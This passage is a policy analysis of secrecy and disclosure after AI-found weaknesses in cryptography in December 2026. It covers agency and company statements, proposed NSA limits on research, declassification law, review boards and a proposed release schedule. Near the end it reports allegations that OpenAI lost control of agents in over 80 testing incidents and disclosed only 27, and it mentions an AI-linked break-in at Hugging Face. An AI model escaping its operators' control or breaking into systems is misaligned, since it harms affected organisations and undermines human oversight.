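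No public document shows that the government classified the findings, and it would have struggled to do so because the discoveries belonged to the companies. The companies describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Soghoian understands that people who know the details are "sworn to secrecy", but does not identify the agreements that bind them. The government may therefore have gained much of the secrecy that classification would have provided through cooperation instead.

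### Five statements in four days

The NSA's notice went to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information. The NSA's joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director addressed the whole country. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) followed that evening. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed it. NIST (2026) published its own statement the next day.

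| Statement | How urgently to act | What it told readers about the threat |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice, 2 December | "Immediately accelerate" | Recent discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat" |
| Joint government statement, 2 December | Upgrade "expeditiously" | There is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Eight companies, 2 December | "As soon as possible" | Nothing |
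| NIST, 3 December | "Aggressively accelerate" | NIST has assessed Anthropic's research and still trusts the post-quantum standards |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Follow the NSA's steps. The two companies will finish their own migration in the first half of 2027 | The weaknesses are real but not "an immediate threat to the public" |

These texts may be consistent with each other. Valsorda suggested that an attack might be barely practical, so that a few rich organisations could use it soon but most criminals could not. The threat would then be immediate but not widespread. This fits what VandeHei's sources said, which was that the companies had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies' later wording was more reassuring, but the phrase "to the public" does not rule out a threat to governments or other valuable targets.

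Most readers had no reason to study the wording this closely. A hospital's technology manager following the NSA notice might work through the weekend to replace certificates, while a colleague following the joint statement might leave the work until spring.

The statements also made it hard to tell two discoveries apart. Anthropic had published its lattice results two days before the warning, and on 2 December Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to those results. NIST then added to the confusion by mentioning Anthropic and the NSA in the same sentence. Soghoian read NIST's expression of confidence as covering only the published lattice work. Anthropic and OpenAI stated on 5 December that the two matters were unrelated, which someone could have said on the first day without helping an attacker.

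### How experts filled the gap

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that the matter was "a big deal" and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects these posts. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear".

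Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that RSA was unaffected, which contradicts Prince's first advice. Prince may have known more than he could say, or he may have been cautious. The public couldn't tell which, and briefing an expert doesn't make him much more useful to them if all he can offer is alarm.

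Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. That advice was sound given what was public. The secrecy did little to change it, because organisations already had good reasons to adopt the new standards.

By 5 December, officials were trying to calm people. "The world is not ending," an unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026). Clayton, the intelligence director, issued a statement about cooperation with the companies. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published only its short statement. Soghoian noticed that NIST's home page and news pages didn't link to it. He thinks NIST should speak for the government on encryption because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, but he concedes that the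 NSA was the most useful source of technical information that week.

### What each group could still do

The NSA gave usefully specific guidance, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Prince*. Operators should list every place they use cryptography, switch on post-quantum settings where they exist and drop weaker elliptic curves. If they can't yet adopt the new standards for certificates that other certificates depend on, they can use P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The NSA still permits 2,048-bit RSA on some old systems.

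Valsorda pointed out that the NSA now accepts a hybrid method that combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to defeat both. The agency had previously discouraged hybrids, but this one is widely available. A clear instruction to use it probably protected more people than an explanation of the weakness would have.

| Group | What the public statements left out | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
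| Operators of national security systems | Which items on the NSA's list were newly weakened, and how badly | Find and replace everything on the list |
| Companies, hospitals and state agencies | Which systems to fix first, and whether emergency work was worth the disruption | Update software and enable post-quantum key agreement |
| Makers of browsers and operating systems without a briefing | The details needed to judge related algorithms | Change the default settings for millions of users |
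| Outside cryptographers | The method, its cost and its limits | Examine Anthropic's lattice papers and help with migration |
| The public | Whether their bank or phone was affected | Install updates |

Some of these groups may have received more information in private. Cloudflare did, and UK officials confirmed on 3 December that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to a report that Tsai quotes. The companies also reported the discovery to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But a small hospital was unlikely to get a briefing, and no state's AI law required the companies to report the discovery.

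The warning didn't say which systems to upgrade first, so organizations could lose time on the wrong ones. Suppose a bank can upgrade ten systems a week and has 200 of them, half using P-256 and half using RSA. If it knows that only P-256 is affected, it can upgrade all the vulnerable systems in ten weeks. Otherwise it might spend those ten weeks on the RSA systems. Soghoian also worries that a rushed migration can take important systems down, and compares it to the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

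Some encrypted data was already at risk because, as the NSA warned, adversaries collect encrypted traffic now to read later. If a foreign service recorded a patient's file in November and a practical attack arrives in 2030, replacing the hospital's encryption in 2027 won't protect that file. Each week of delay adds to what an adversary may later be able to read, even if nobody can carry out the attack today.

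Withholding the method was justified. Publishing it could have let others repeat or improve the attack long before most organisations had migrated, and a weakness in mathematics, unlike a software flaw, can't be fixed by patching a single program. There was apparently no intelligence source to protect, so under the break-even rule the case for secrecy depended almost entirely on the harm the details would cause.

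Withholding the name of the affected algorithm is harder to justify. Valsorda inferred a likely answer on the day of the notice, and a foreign code-breaking agency could have done the same. Official confirmation would still have helped such an agency decide where to use its computing power, and might have caused more alarm. But if Valsorda is right, the agencies could have said, without revealing how the attack worked, that 256-bit curves were weaker than expected, that attacks remained very expensive, and that operators should replace those curves before replacing RSA.

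The companies and the government could also have let independent cryptographers check the finding in confidence and report on its severity. Soghoian recommends that cryptographers receive briefings and be free to talk about them. Kaminsky won over doubters this way in 2008, by briefing them privately.

### Why bitcoin fell

Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. Caputo and colleagues reported that cybersecurity shares soared as cryptocurrencies plunged. Investors presumably expected cybersecurity companies to get a rush of work replacing old encryption.

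The secrecy probably made prices more volatile, because traders had to guess whether attackers could soon forge bitcoin transactions. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes "an information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable.

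But investors also had real reasons to sell. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a weakness in such curves could directly threaten their money. Replacing the signatures would require agreement across a network that nobody controls. If the government had publicly named the algorithm and it was this one, the price might have fallen further.

Rumours had also begun before the warning. Caputo and colleagues describe speculation that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Anthropic's lattice announcement then alarmed some readers on 30 November. Nobody has separated the effects of the rumours, the discovery and the secrecy, so it would be wrong to blame the whole fall on the secrecy.

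### Two findings that Anthropic published

In July, Anthropic had published an attack on a different system, HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum signatures that had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com later reported.

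Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication gave attackers nothing to break into. It also stopped the government from adopting a weak standard. Cryptographers normally work this way, attacking each other's proposals in public and keeping the ones that survive.

The lattice results of 30 November were more sensitive because they concerned standards that organisations had begun to adopt. Anthropic shared them before publication with the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the group found that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, but said they lowered its long-term confidence in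 the kind of lattices the standards use.

The lattice results caused confusion even though they were public. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash among security experts, and many readers apparently mistook the theoretical attack for a practical one. But anyone with the skill could read the papers and correct the mistake. Valsorda found them reassuring, since they suggested that the AI companies had searched the new standards hard and found nothing worse. Nobody outside the restricted group can examine the weakness behind the NSA's warning in the same way.

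Anthropic had good reason to publish two of the attacks and withhold the other. One published attack was on a system nobody used and the other was one nobody could carry out, whereas the withheld attack affects deployed encryption and may become practical. If Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, as Reuters' source said, the company still published the lattice results a month or more later.

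### The NSA's proposed rules for research

The NSA wants to go beyond a temporary pause, according to the two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. It has shared three proposals with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking finding made with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

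Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, so the NSA may not be the agency in charge. A clearance rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, as *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) also reported.

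The main argument for restrictions is that a mathematical method is easy to steal and cannot be taken back afterward. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials were already worried about theft by China. A thief might need only a few pages of notes, and defenders would then need years to replace equipment around the world. Theft is less likely if fewer people see those notes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports a strong role for the government. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His support matters because OpenAI gives up some freedom under such a policy, though clearance rules may also burden a large company less than its smaller competitors.

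VandeHei wrote that the government's handling of the episode "seems like smart, proactive thinking". The companies reported a danger before anyone is known to have exploited it, and the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. All three companies welcomed the warning and the guidance that followed. The early warning deserves praise, but VandeHei's article doesn't discuss clearances, a first look or limits on users, so it offers little support for making the restrictions permanent.

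Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is the best-known opponent of slowing research. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a Chinese laboratory finds the same weakness while American researchers are waiting for permission, Americans will keep using bad encryption without knowing it. The companies added that people come to trust systems that survive repeated attempts to break them.

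Goldwasser's argument is strongest against a long halt. A short pause may still be worthwhile if it gives operators time to replace an algorithm before others find the attack. How long it should last depends on how far behind the other laboratories are, which outsiders can't judge. But Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the same few months, which suggests that such discoveries aren't very hard for a company with a strong enough model.

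Industry leaders and independent experts insist that controls on research would damage national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). Soghoian says that telling the companies to stop would be unwise and futile.

Clearances look like the worst of the three proposals. They would bring to mathematics the same delays, citizenship rules and barriers between colleagues that hamper the diagnosis of incidents. If companies did the work under classified contracts, the government could also claim that they had produced the results for it, which might let it classify mathematics that it can't classify today.

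The case for a first look is stronger, since Anthropic and OpenAI already report serious findings voluntarily. But the NSA might keep a weakness secret in order to exploit it. A rule could reduce that risk by requiring that each finding go to NIST at the same time and setting a deadline for the government to warn users or justify further delay. None of the reported proposals includes such a deadline.

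**Limits on customers** have already begun. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Blocking help with attacks on deployed systems seems reasonable. But a student checking a new cipher and a criminal attacking an old one may ask similar questions, so a strict filter would block useful work. It also wouldn't stop anyone who downloads a capable model and runs it themselves.

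### Earlier limits on cryptography research

The government has tried to restrict private cryptography before. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office placed secrecy orders on two patent applications. One was for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle. After protests and newspaper coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

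The NSA then sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers did submit papers, and the system avoided another confrontation like the one in 1978.

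A 1989 case showed that voluntary review couldn't stop everyone who had seen a paper from sharing it. Xerox sent the NSA a paper in which its researcher Ralph Merkle described new ciphers, and the agency persuaded the company not to publish it. But someone who had a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. int08h recalls that Phil Zimmermann spent three years under federal investigation after his encryption program PGP spread overseas. The engineer Phil Karn could export a book containing encryption code, but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government relaxed the rules in 2000.

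A first look would resemble the 1981 system if companies could refuse, but a clearance requirement would go much further. The comparison is imperfect because in the 1980s a discovery usually took a specialist months or years, and only a few experts could use it. An AI company can now run thousands of attempts at once, so a single careless project may be more dangerous. The ideas are still just as hard to contain once several groups can find them.

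Keeping an earlier attack on encryption secret arguably protected the public. IBM's designers discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers in 1974, while working on what became the Data Encryption Standard. They strengthened the cipher against it, so users of the standard were safe from the attack, and they kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Academic researchers had published the method by 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed this history in 1994. In 2026, users still have to replace the affected encryption, so secrecy protects them only while the replacement is under way.

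### A delay that outsiders can't measure

Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish "exact discovery timelines". They may have a good reason, since the dates could help a rival work out which model made the discovery and how long the search took. But without the dates, outsiders cannot calculate how long the public waited for the warning.

The reported dates allow only rough guesses about the time between the discovery and the NSA's notice. If Anthropic paused because it had already found its weakness, the gap was at least 32 days, because October ended 32 days before 2 December. If the first private conversations, at the start of summer, concerned a confirmed weakness, the gap could have been more than five months. But those conversations may have been about general progress in mathematics, with the important finding coming much later.

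A one-month gap might be reasonable, because the companies had to check the attack, the NSA had to judge what resources it required, and someone had to write guidance that operators could follow. Five months would be harder to defend, particularly while adversaries were collecting encrypted traffic. VandeHei's report that the warning came sooner than the companies expected doesn't show that the gap was reasonable, because they may have expected a very long delay.

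The NSA may also have known about the weakness before the companies did. Wang suspects that it knew by 2015, when it stopped recommending P-256. A more ordinary explanation is that the agency was replacing a two-level system with a single, stronger standard for all classified information. The IBM case shows that the NSA has known about attacks long before the public, but it isn't evidence that the agency knew about this one. If Wang is right, the delay was more than ten years, and the NSA had a source of intelligence to lose after all.

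## Declassifying the record and reviewing the response

An agency may have good reason to keep a fact secret during an incident but none a month later, once the developer has fixed the flaw or the attackers have changed their methods. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification. But officials rarely review an old document unless someone asks, so a record can stay secret long after the reason for secrecy has gone.

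### Who can declassify

The official who classified a document can declassify it. So can that official's successor, a supervisor with the power to classify, or anyone the agency has authorized in writing to declassify. If an incident report contains classified information from several agencies, each agency normally decides whether to declassify its own part.

The director of national intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities, or order an agency to do so. He must first consult the agency's head but doesn't need the agency's agreement, so Clayton, as director, could probably release an NSA finding about an AI model over the NSA's objection. But he also chairs the AI task force, so he could be deciding whether to publish evidence of his own mistakes.

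The president can declassify anything classified under the order, but discussing a secret in public may not declassify it. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that a tweet by Trump about payments to Syrian rebels had not declassified the CIA's records on the subject. If a president posts about an AI incident, agencies may still be able to withhold their records of it.

Congress can also require declassification by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) cites a law that directed the director of national intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the September 2001 attacks. That word left the director wide discretion, so a law about an AI incident should list the documents to be declassified and set a deadline.

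Under section 3.1(d) of the order, an agency's head or senior classification official can release information that still meets every test for classification in "exceptional cases" if the public interest outweighs the expected damage. Suppose an intercept shows that someone has tampered with a medical model, and hospitals can't find the fault without a detail that would expose the source. The official could decide that protecting patients matters more than protecting the source. The section sets no deadline for that decision, and a hospital couldn't ask a court to enforce the section.

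### Requests and the appeals panel

Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document, a procedure called mandatory declassification review. They have to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard if its existence is secret. Intelligence agencies accept these requests only from individual US citizens and permanent residents, so an AI developer couldn't file one with the NSA in its own name.

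The procedure also excludes many of the records people would want after an AI incident. Agencies don't have to review operational files that Congress has exempted from public-records searches, or information involved in a pending lawsuit. Papers written by the president's staff, or by boards the president appointed, are exempt while that president is in office. The Super Intelligence Force's papers would probably be exempt until Trump leaves office.

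An agency has a year to make its first decision and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. A requester who loses, or gets no answer in time, can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser's staff. Only the president can overturn its decisions.

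The panel often disagrees with the agencies. In fiscal year 2024 it reviewed 33 documents and released 20 in full and six in part, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The sample is small. Some of the documents were also decades old, and agencies might have a better case for withholding recent ones.

It is also slow. That year the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, while 34 new ones arrived. At that rate, its backlog of about 1,200 cases would take 50 years to clear. Two of the decided cases had case numbers from 2014 and 2015. The panel doesn't take cases in the order they arrive, as LLRX's *Unlocking History* points out, so appellants have little idea when it will reach theirs.

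In August 2026 the panel's backlog still exceeded 1,200 cases. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes more than half of them to agencies that missed their deadlines. Under new rules in the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), the panel can send those cases back, which gives the agency another year for a first decision or another 180 days for an appeal. This may shorten the panel's queue, but a requester who has already waited a year without an answer may have to wait another. A more useful change requires agencies to update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings, so one decision about a model's test results could open similar records elsewhere.

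### Automatic release after 25 years

Classified records of permanent historical value normally become public at the end of the year in which they turn 25. A report written in December 2026 would become public on 31 December 2051, when the systems it describes will probably be obsolete.

Agencies can exempt records that would expose a human source, weaken an intelligence method still in use, harm American code-making or code-breaking, or reveal current weaknesses in important infrastructure. Many NSA records about AI could fit one of these descriptions. Agencies must open most exempt records after 50 years, but they can seek approval to keep some secret for 75. The order also makes a standing exception to the 50-year limit for the identities of human sources and key designs for weapons of mass destruction.

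Automatic release will therefore help historians more than engineers. But software could speed up reviews done before then. The Information Security Oversight Office reports that the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024. Incident records would be harder to review, because old cables follow a familiar format, while a model's transcripts may contain secrets that no reviewer has seen before.

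### Intelligence released before the invasion of Ukraine

Governments can declassify intelligence much faster when their leaders want it made public. In autumn 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. President Biden had officials share the evidence with allies and then release parts of it to the public.

The White House's national security staff coordinated the releases. The intelligence agencies checked the proposed wording and removed details that could expose their sources. They do the same work when they write a tear-line, but here the White House was asking for the text and wanted it quickly.

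On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post reported that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. The report drew partly on an unclassified intelligence document with satellite photographs. In January the US government said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack that it could blame on Ukraine. On 3 February it described a Russian plan for a fake video with corpses and actors playing mourners. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman pointed only to the government's own statement. Many people remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and wanted more evidence than that statement.

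Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, so the disclosures failed to deter it. They probably helped the allies agree on sanctions quickly and made Russia's excuses for the war less convincing. The fake video never appeared, but nobody outside Russia can tell whether exposing the plan stopped it.

The disclosures also didn't convince everyone. France's top military officer later said French analysts had expected the cost of an invasion to deter Russia. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic, and said after the invasion that preparing the public earlier would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. American agencies were right about the attack but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

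The decision had to come from the president because officials who release a secret on their own authority will get the blame if a source disappears. Biden took on that responsibility. The agencies already had the power to declassify, and his interest gave them a reason to use it every week.

If a foreign government planned to use a stolen AI model in an attack, publishing intelligence about the plan could disrupt it and help allies prepare. A developer's logs could support the published account, as commercial satellite photographs of Russian troops supported US warnings in 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine.

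But the government had months to prepare its disclosures about Ukraine, while an AI attack could be over in hours. Diplomats could also act on a general description of Russia's plans, but engineers need version numbers and file names. Most AI incidents, such as a model damaging a few hospitals, won't get the president's attention, so a lower-ranking official needs standing permission to release information.

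### Classified reviews and public inquiries

Responders also need to find out what went wrong with the response itself. Inspectors general can read classified files and question staff, but their reports on intelligence agencies often stay secret. The director of national intelligence can stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to Congress. As director, Clayton could therefore block a review of a response he had led.

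The congressional intelligence committees are more independent, but they are slow to publish. The Senate committee's volume on the 2016 attacks on election systems came out in July 2019 with many passages blacked out. A state could hardly use it to prepare for the next election if the passages it needed were redacted.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a better model for informing the public. It brought together government officials and private experts to study major cyber incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022.

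The Cyber Safety Review Board's third report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), examined how hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge login tokens that the company's systems accepted. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021.

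The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because it paid for a premium service that logged who opened each mailbox. The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge. Customers could act on that recommendation without knowing anything about American intelligence on China.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for how the hackers had got the key, including a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. It still didn't know how they got it when the board finished its review. The company published a probable cause in September 2023, then admitted to the board in November that this account was inaccurate. It didn't correct the public version until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

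The board interviewed 20 organisations and had full cooperation from the intelligence agencies. Even so, it published an unclassified report seven months after the government announced the review. It protected some contributors by marking their footnotes "Anonymized". Readers can't check the evidence for those statements, but that is a reasonable trade-off for a report that everyone can read.

| Review | Access to secrets | What the public gets | Main weakness |
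|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Agency files and staff | Sometimes a summary | The director of national intelligence can stop some investigations |
| Congressional intelligence committee | Classified documents and closed hearings | A report with deletions, often years later | It relies on the agencies to clear its text |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, until 2025 | Agency briefings and voluntary interviews | A full unclassified report | It had no subpoena power, and officials could dismiss its members |

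Because of the last weakness, the board lost all its members in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees. In a memo quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), the department said it wanted to eliminate "the misuse of resources". The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. Moussouris, a former member, predicted in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that any replacements would have to start again, because interview notes alone would not give them the full context.

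In February 2025, the nominee for deputy secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told senators that the department would rebuild the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Four senators asked it to hurry that May, according to Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). By 20 November 2026 there was still no board, and Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, complained that nobody independent would examine Salt Typhoon or that month's string of technology outages.

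Senator Ed Markey has proposed a stronger successor (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Its five Senate-confirmed members would serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. They could subpoena witnesses and study near misses as well as successful attacks by AI agents, but they wouldn't assign legal blame. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a separate proposal in November.

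A board like Markey's would be clearly better than leaving the companies to investigate themselves. METR's investigation of the July break-in was valuable, but METR needed OpenAI's invitation. The bill focuses too narrowly on hacks of federal systems and critical infrastructure, because a model can also do serious harm through bad medical advice. The board should also have the power to examine the government's own response, with cleared staff who can read the intelligence and put what they can't publish in a classified annex.

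Congress may start its own inquiries sooner. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats signalled plans in December to investigate AI companies over hacks by their models. Public hearings would reach more people than a closed session of an intelligence committee, though members of Congress may be more interested in assigning blame than in finding out what went wrong.

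### What courts can uncover

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not volunteer. The federal government can limit this through the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim.

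The leading case arose from the 1948 crash in Georgia of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died. The widows of three civilian victims sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the document. In 2000 a daughter of one of the victims found the declassified report, which contained little about the secret equipment but described maintenance failures that could have helped the widows' case. Courts later refused to reopen the settlement, partly because details about the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time.

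An AI incident could produce a similar dispute. A hospital might sue a developer over a failed model, and the government might object that the diagnosis of the failure contains secret intelligence. The judge could exclude that evidence and let the hospital rely on the developer's logs. But if the developer couldn't defend itself without the secret evidence, the judge might dismiss the case, and the hospital would get nothing even if the model was at fault.

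The state secrets privilege can still apply to information that is already public. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government block testimony about a CIA prison in Poland that journalists and a European court had already described, because confirmation from CIA contractors could still do harm. A leaked report about an AI incident might therefore be no use in court.

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

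California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes to the company's conduct, make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

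No court has ruled on these allegations. There is no public sign that the federal government has claimed the state secrets privilege in the case. It would have little reason to, because the case involves no known intelligence source.

The suit is still a limited way to learn about an incident. Lawyers will look for evidence of blame, a settlement could leave the records sealed, and OpenAI's staff may become more careful about what they write down. A state court also can't simply order the NSA to hand over its files. If California wanted to know how federal agencies had responded, it would probably need a separate federal case or help from Congress.

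### A proposed release schedule

The table below is a proposal, not an existing rule. It draws on the disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine, the review board's Microsoft report, and the deadlines that companies and agencies already follow in other settings. The proposed deadlines run from the time the lead agency confirms the incident.

| Deadline | What becomes public | Who decides | What justifies an extension |
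|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The affected products and versions, what users should do, and whether the government is withholding anything | The lead agency, after consulting the developer | A specific step that publication would ruin, such as removing an intruder. Up to 7 more days |
| 30 days | When the developer and government each learned of the incident, who was affected, the likely cause and how confident investigators are | The director of national intelligence for intelligence, and the developer for its own records | A named danger to a source, or a flaw that users can't yet fix. Up to 30 days at a time |
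| 1 year | An independent report on the causes and the response, with any remaining secrets in a classified annex | The review board for its findings, and each agency for its own secrets | A source still at risk, or a trial that publication would seriously damage. Up to 6 months at a time |

The first deadline is short because users need instructions before an explanation. Thirty days is demanding but realistic, since METR's team published its findings 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the July incident. The review board took seven months to review the Microsoft case, so a year leaves time for a harder investigation and for clearing the text for release.

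If an agency extends classification past the scheduled release date, it should withhold only the sentence or number that would do harm and release the rest on time. It should give its reason in writing, and avoiding embarrassment would not count as one. It should also set an end date and explain what will have changed by then. If nobody renews the extension, the agency should publish the withheld material when it ends.

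The lead agency could approve the first extension itself, but someone else should approve the next. The best candidate is the head of the Information Security Oversight Office, who can already order an agency to declassify information it classified in breach of the rules. The agency could appeal to the president, as it can now. Outside approval would also reduce Clayton's conflict of interest when the record concerns his own task force.

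A president could impose the schedule on federal agencies by executive order. Developers would need to agree to their part of it, perhaps in the White House accord, unless Congress made it mandatory by law. An independent report would also require a new review board, because the old one has no members.

The second deadline for the December 2026 encryption warning would fall on 1 January 2027, counting from the NSA's notice. The government would then have to name the affected algorithms and say when it learned of the weaknesses, or explain in writing what harm disclosure would do. The same rule would apply to the dates when the companies discovered the weaknesses. The method of attack could stay secret for much longer. After the first year, that would require a new decision every six months, based on how many important systems still used the old encryption.
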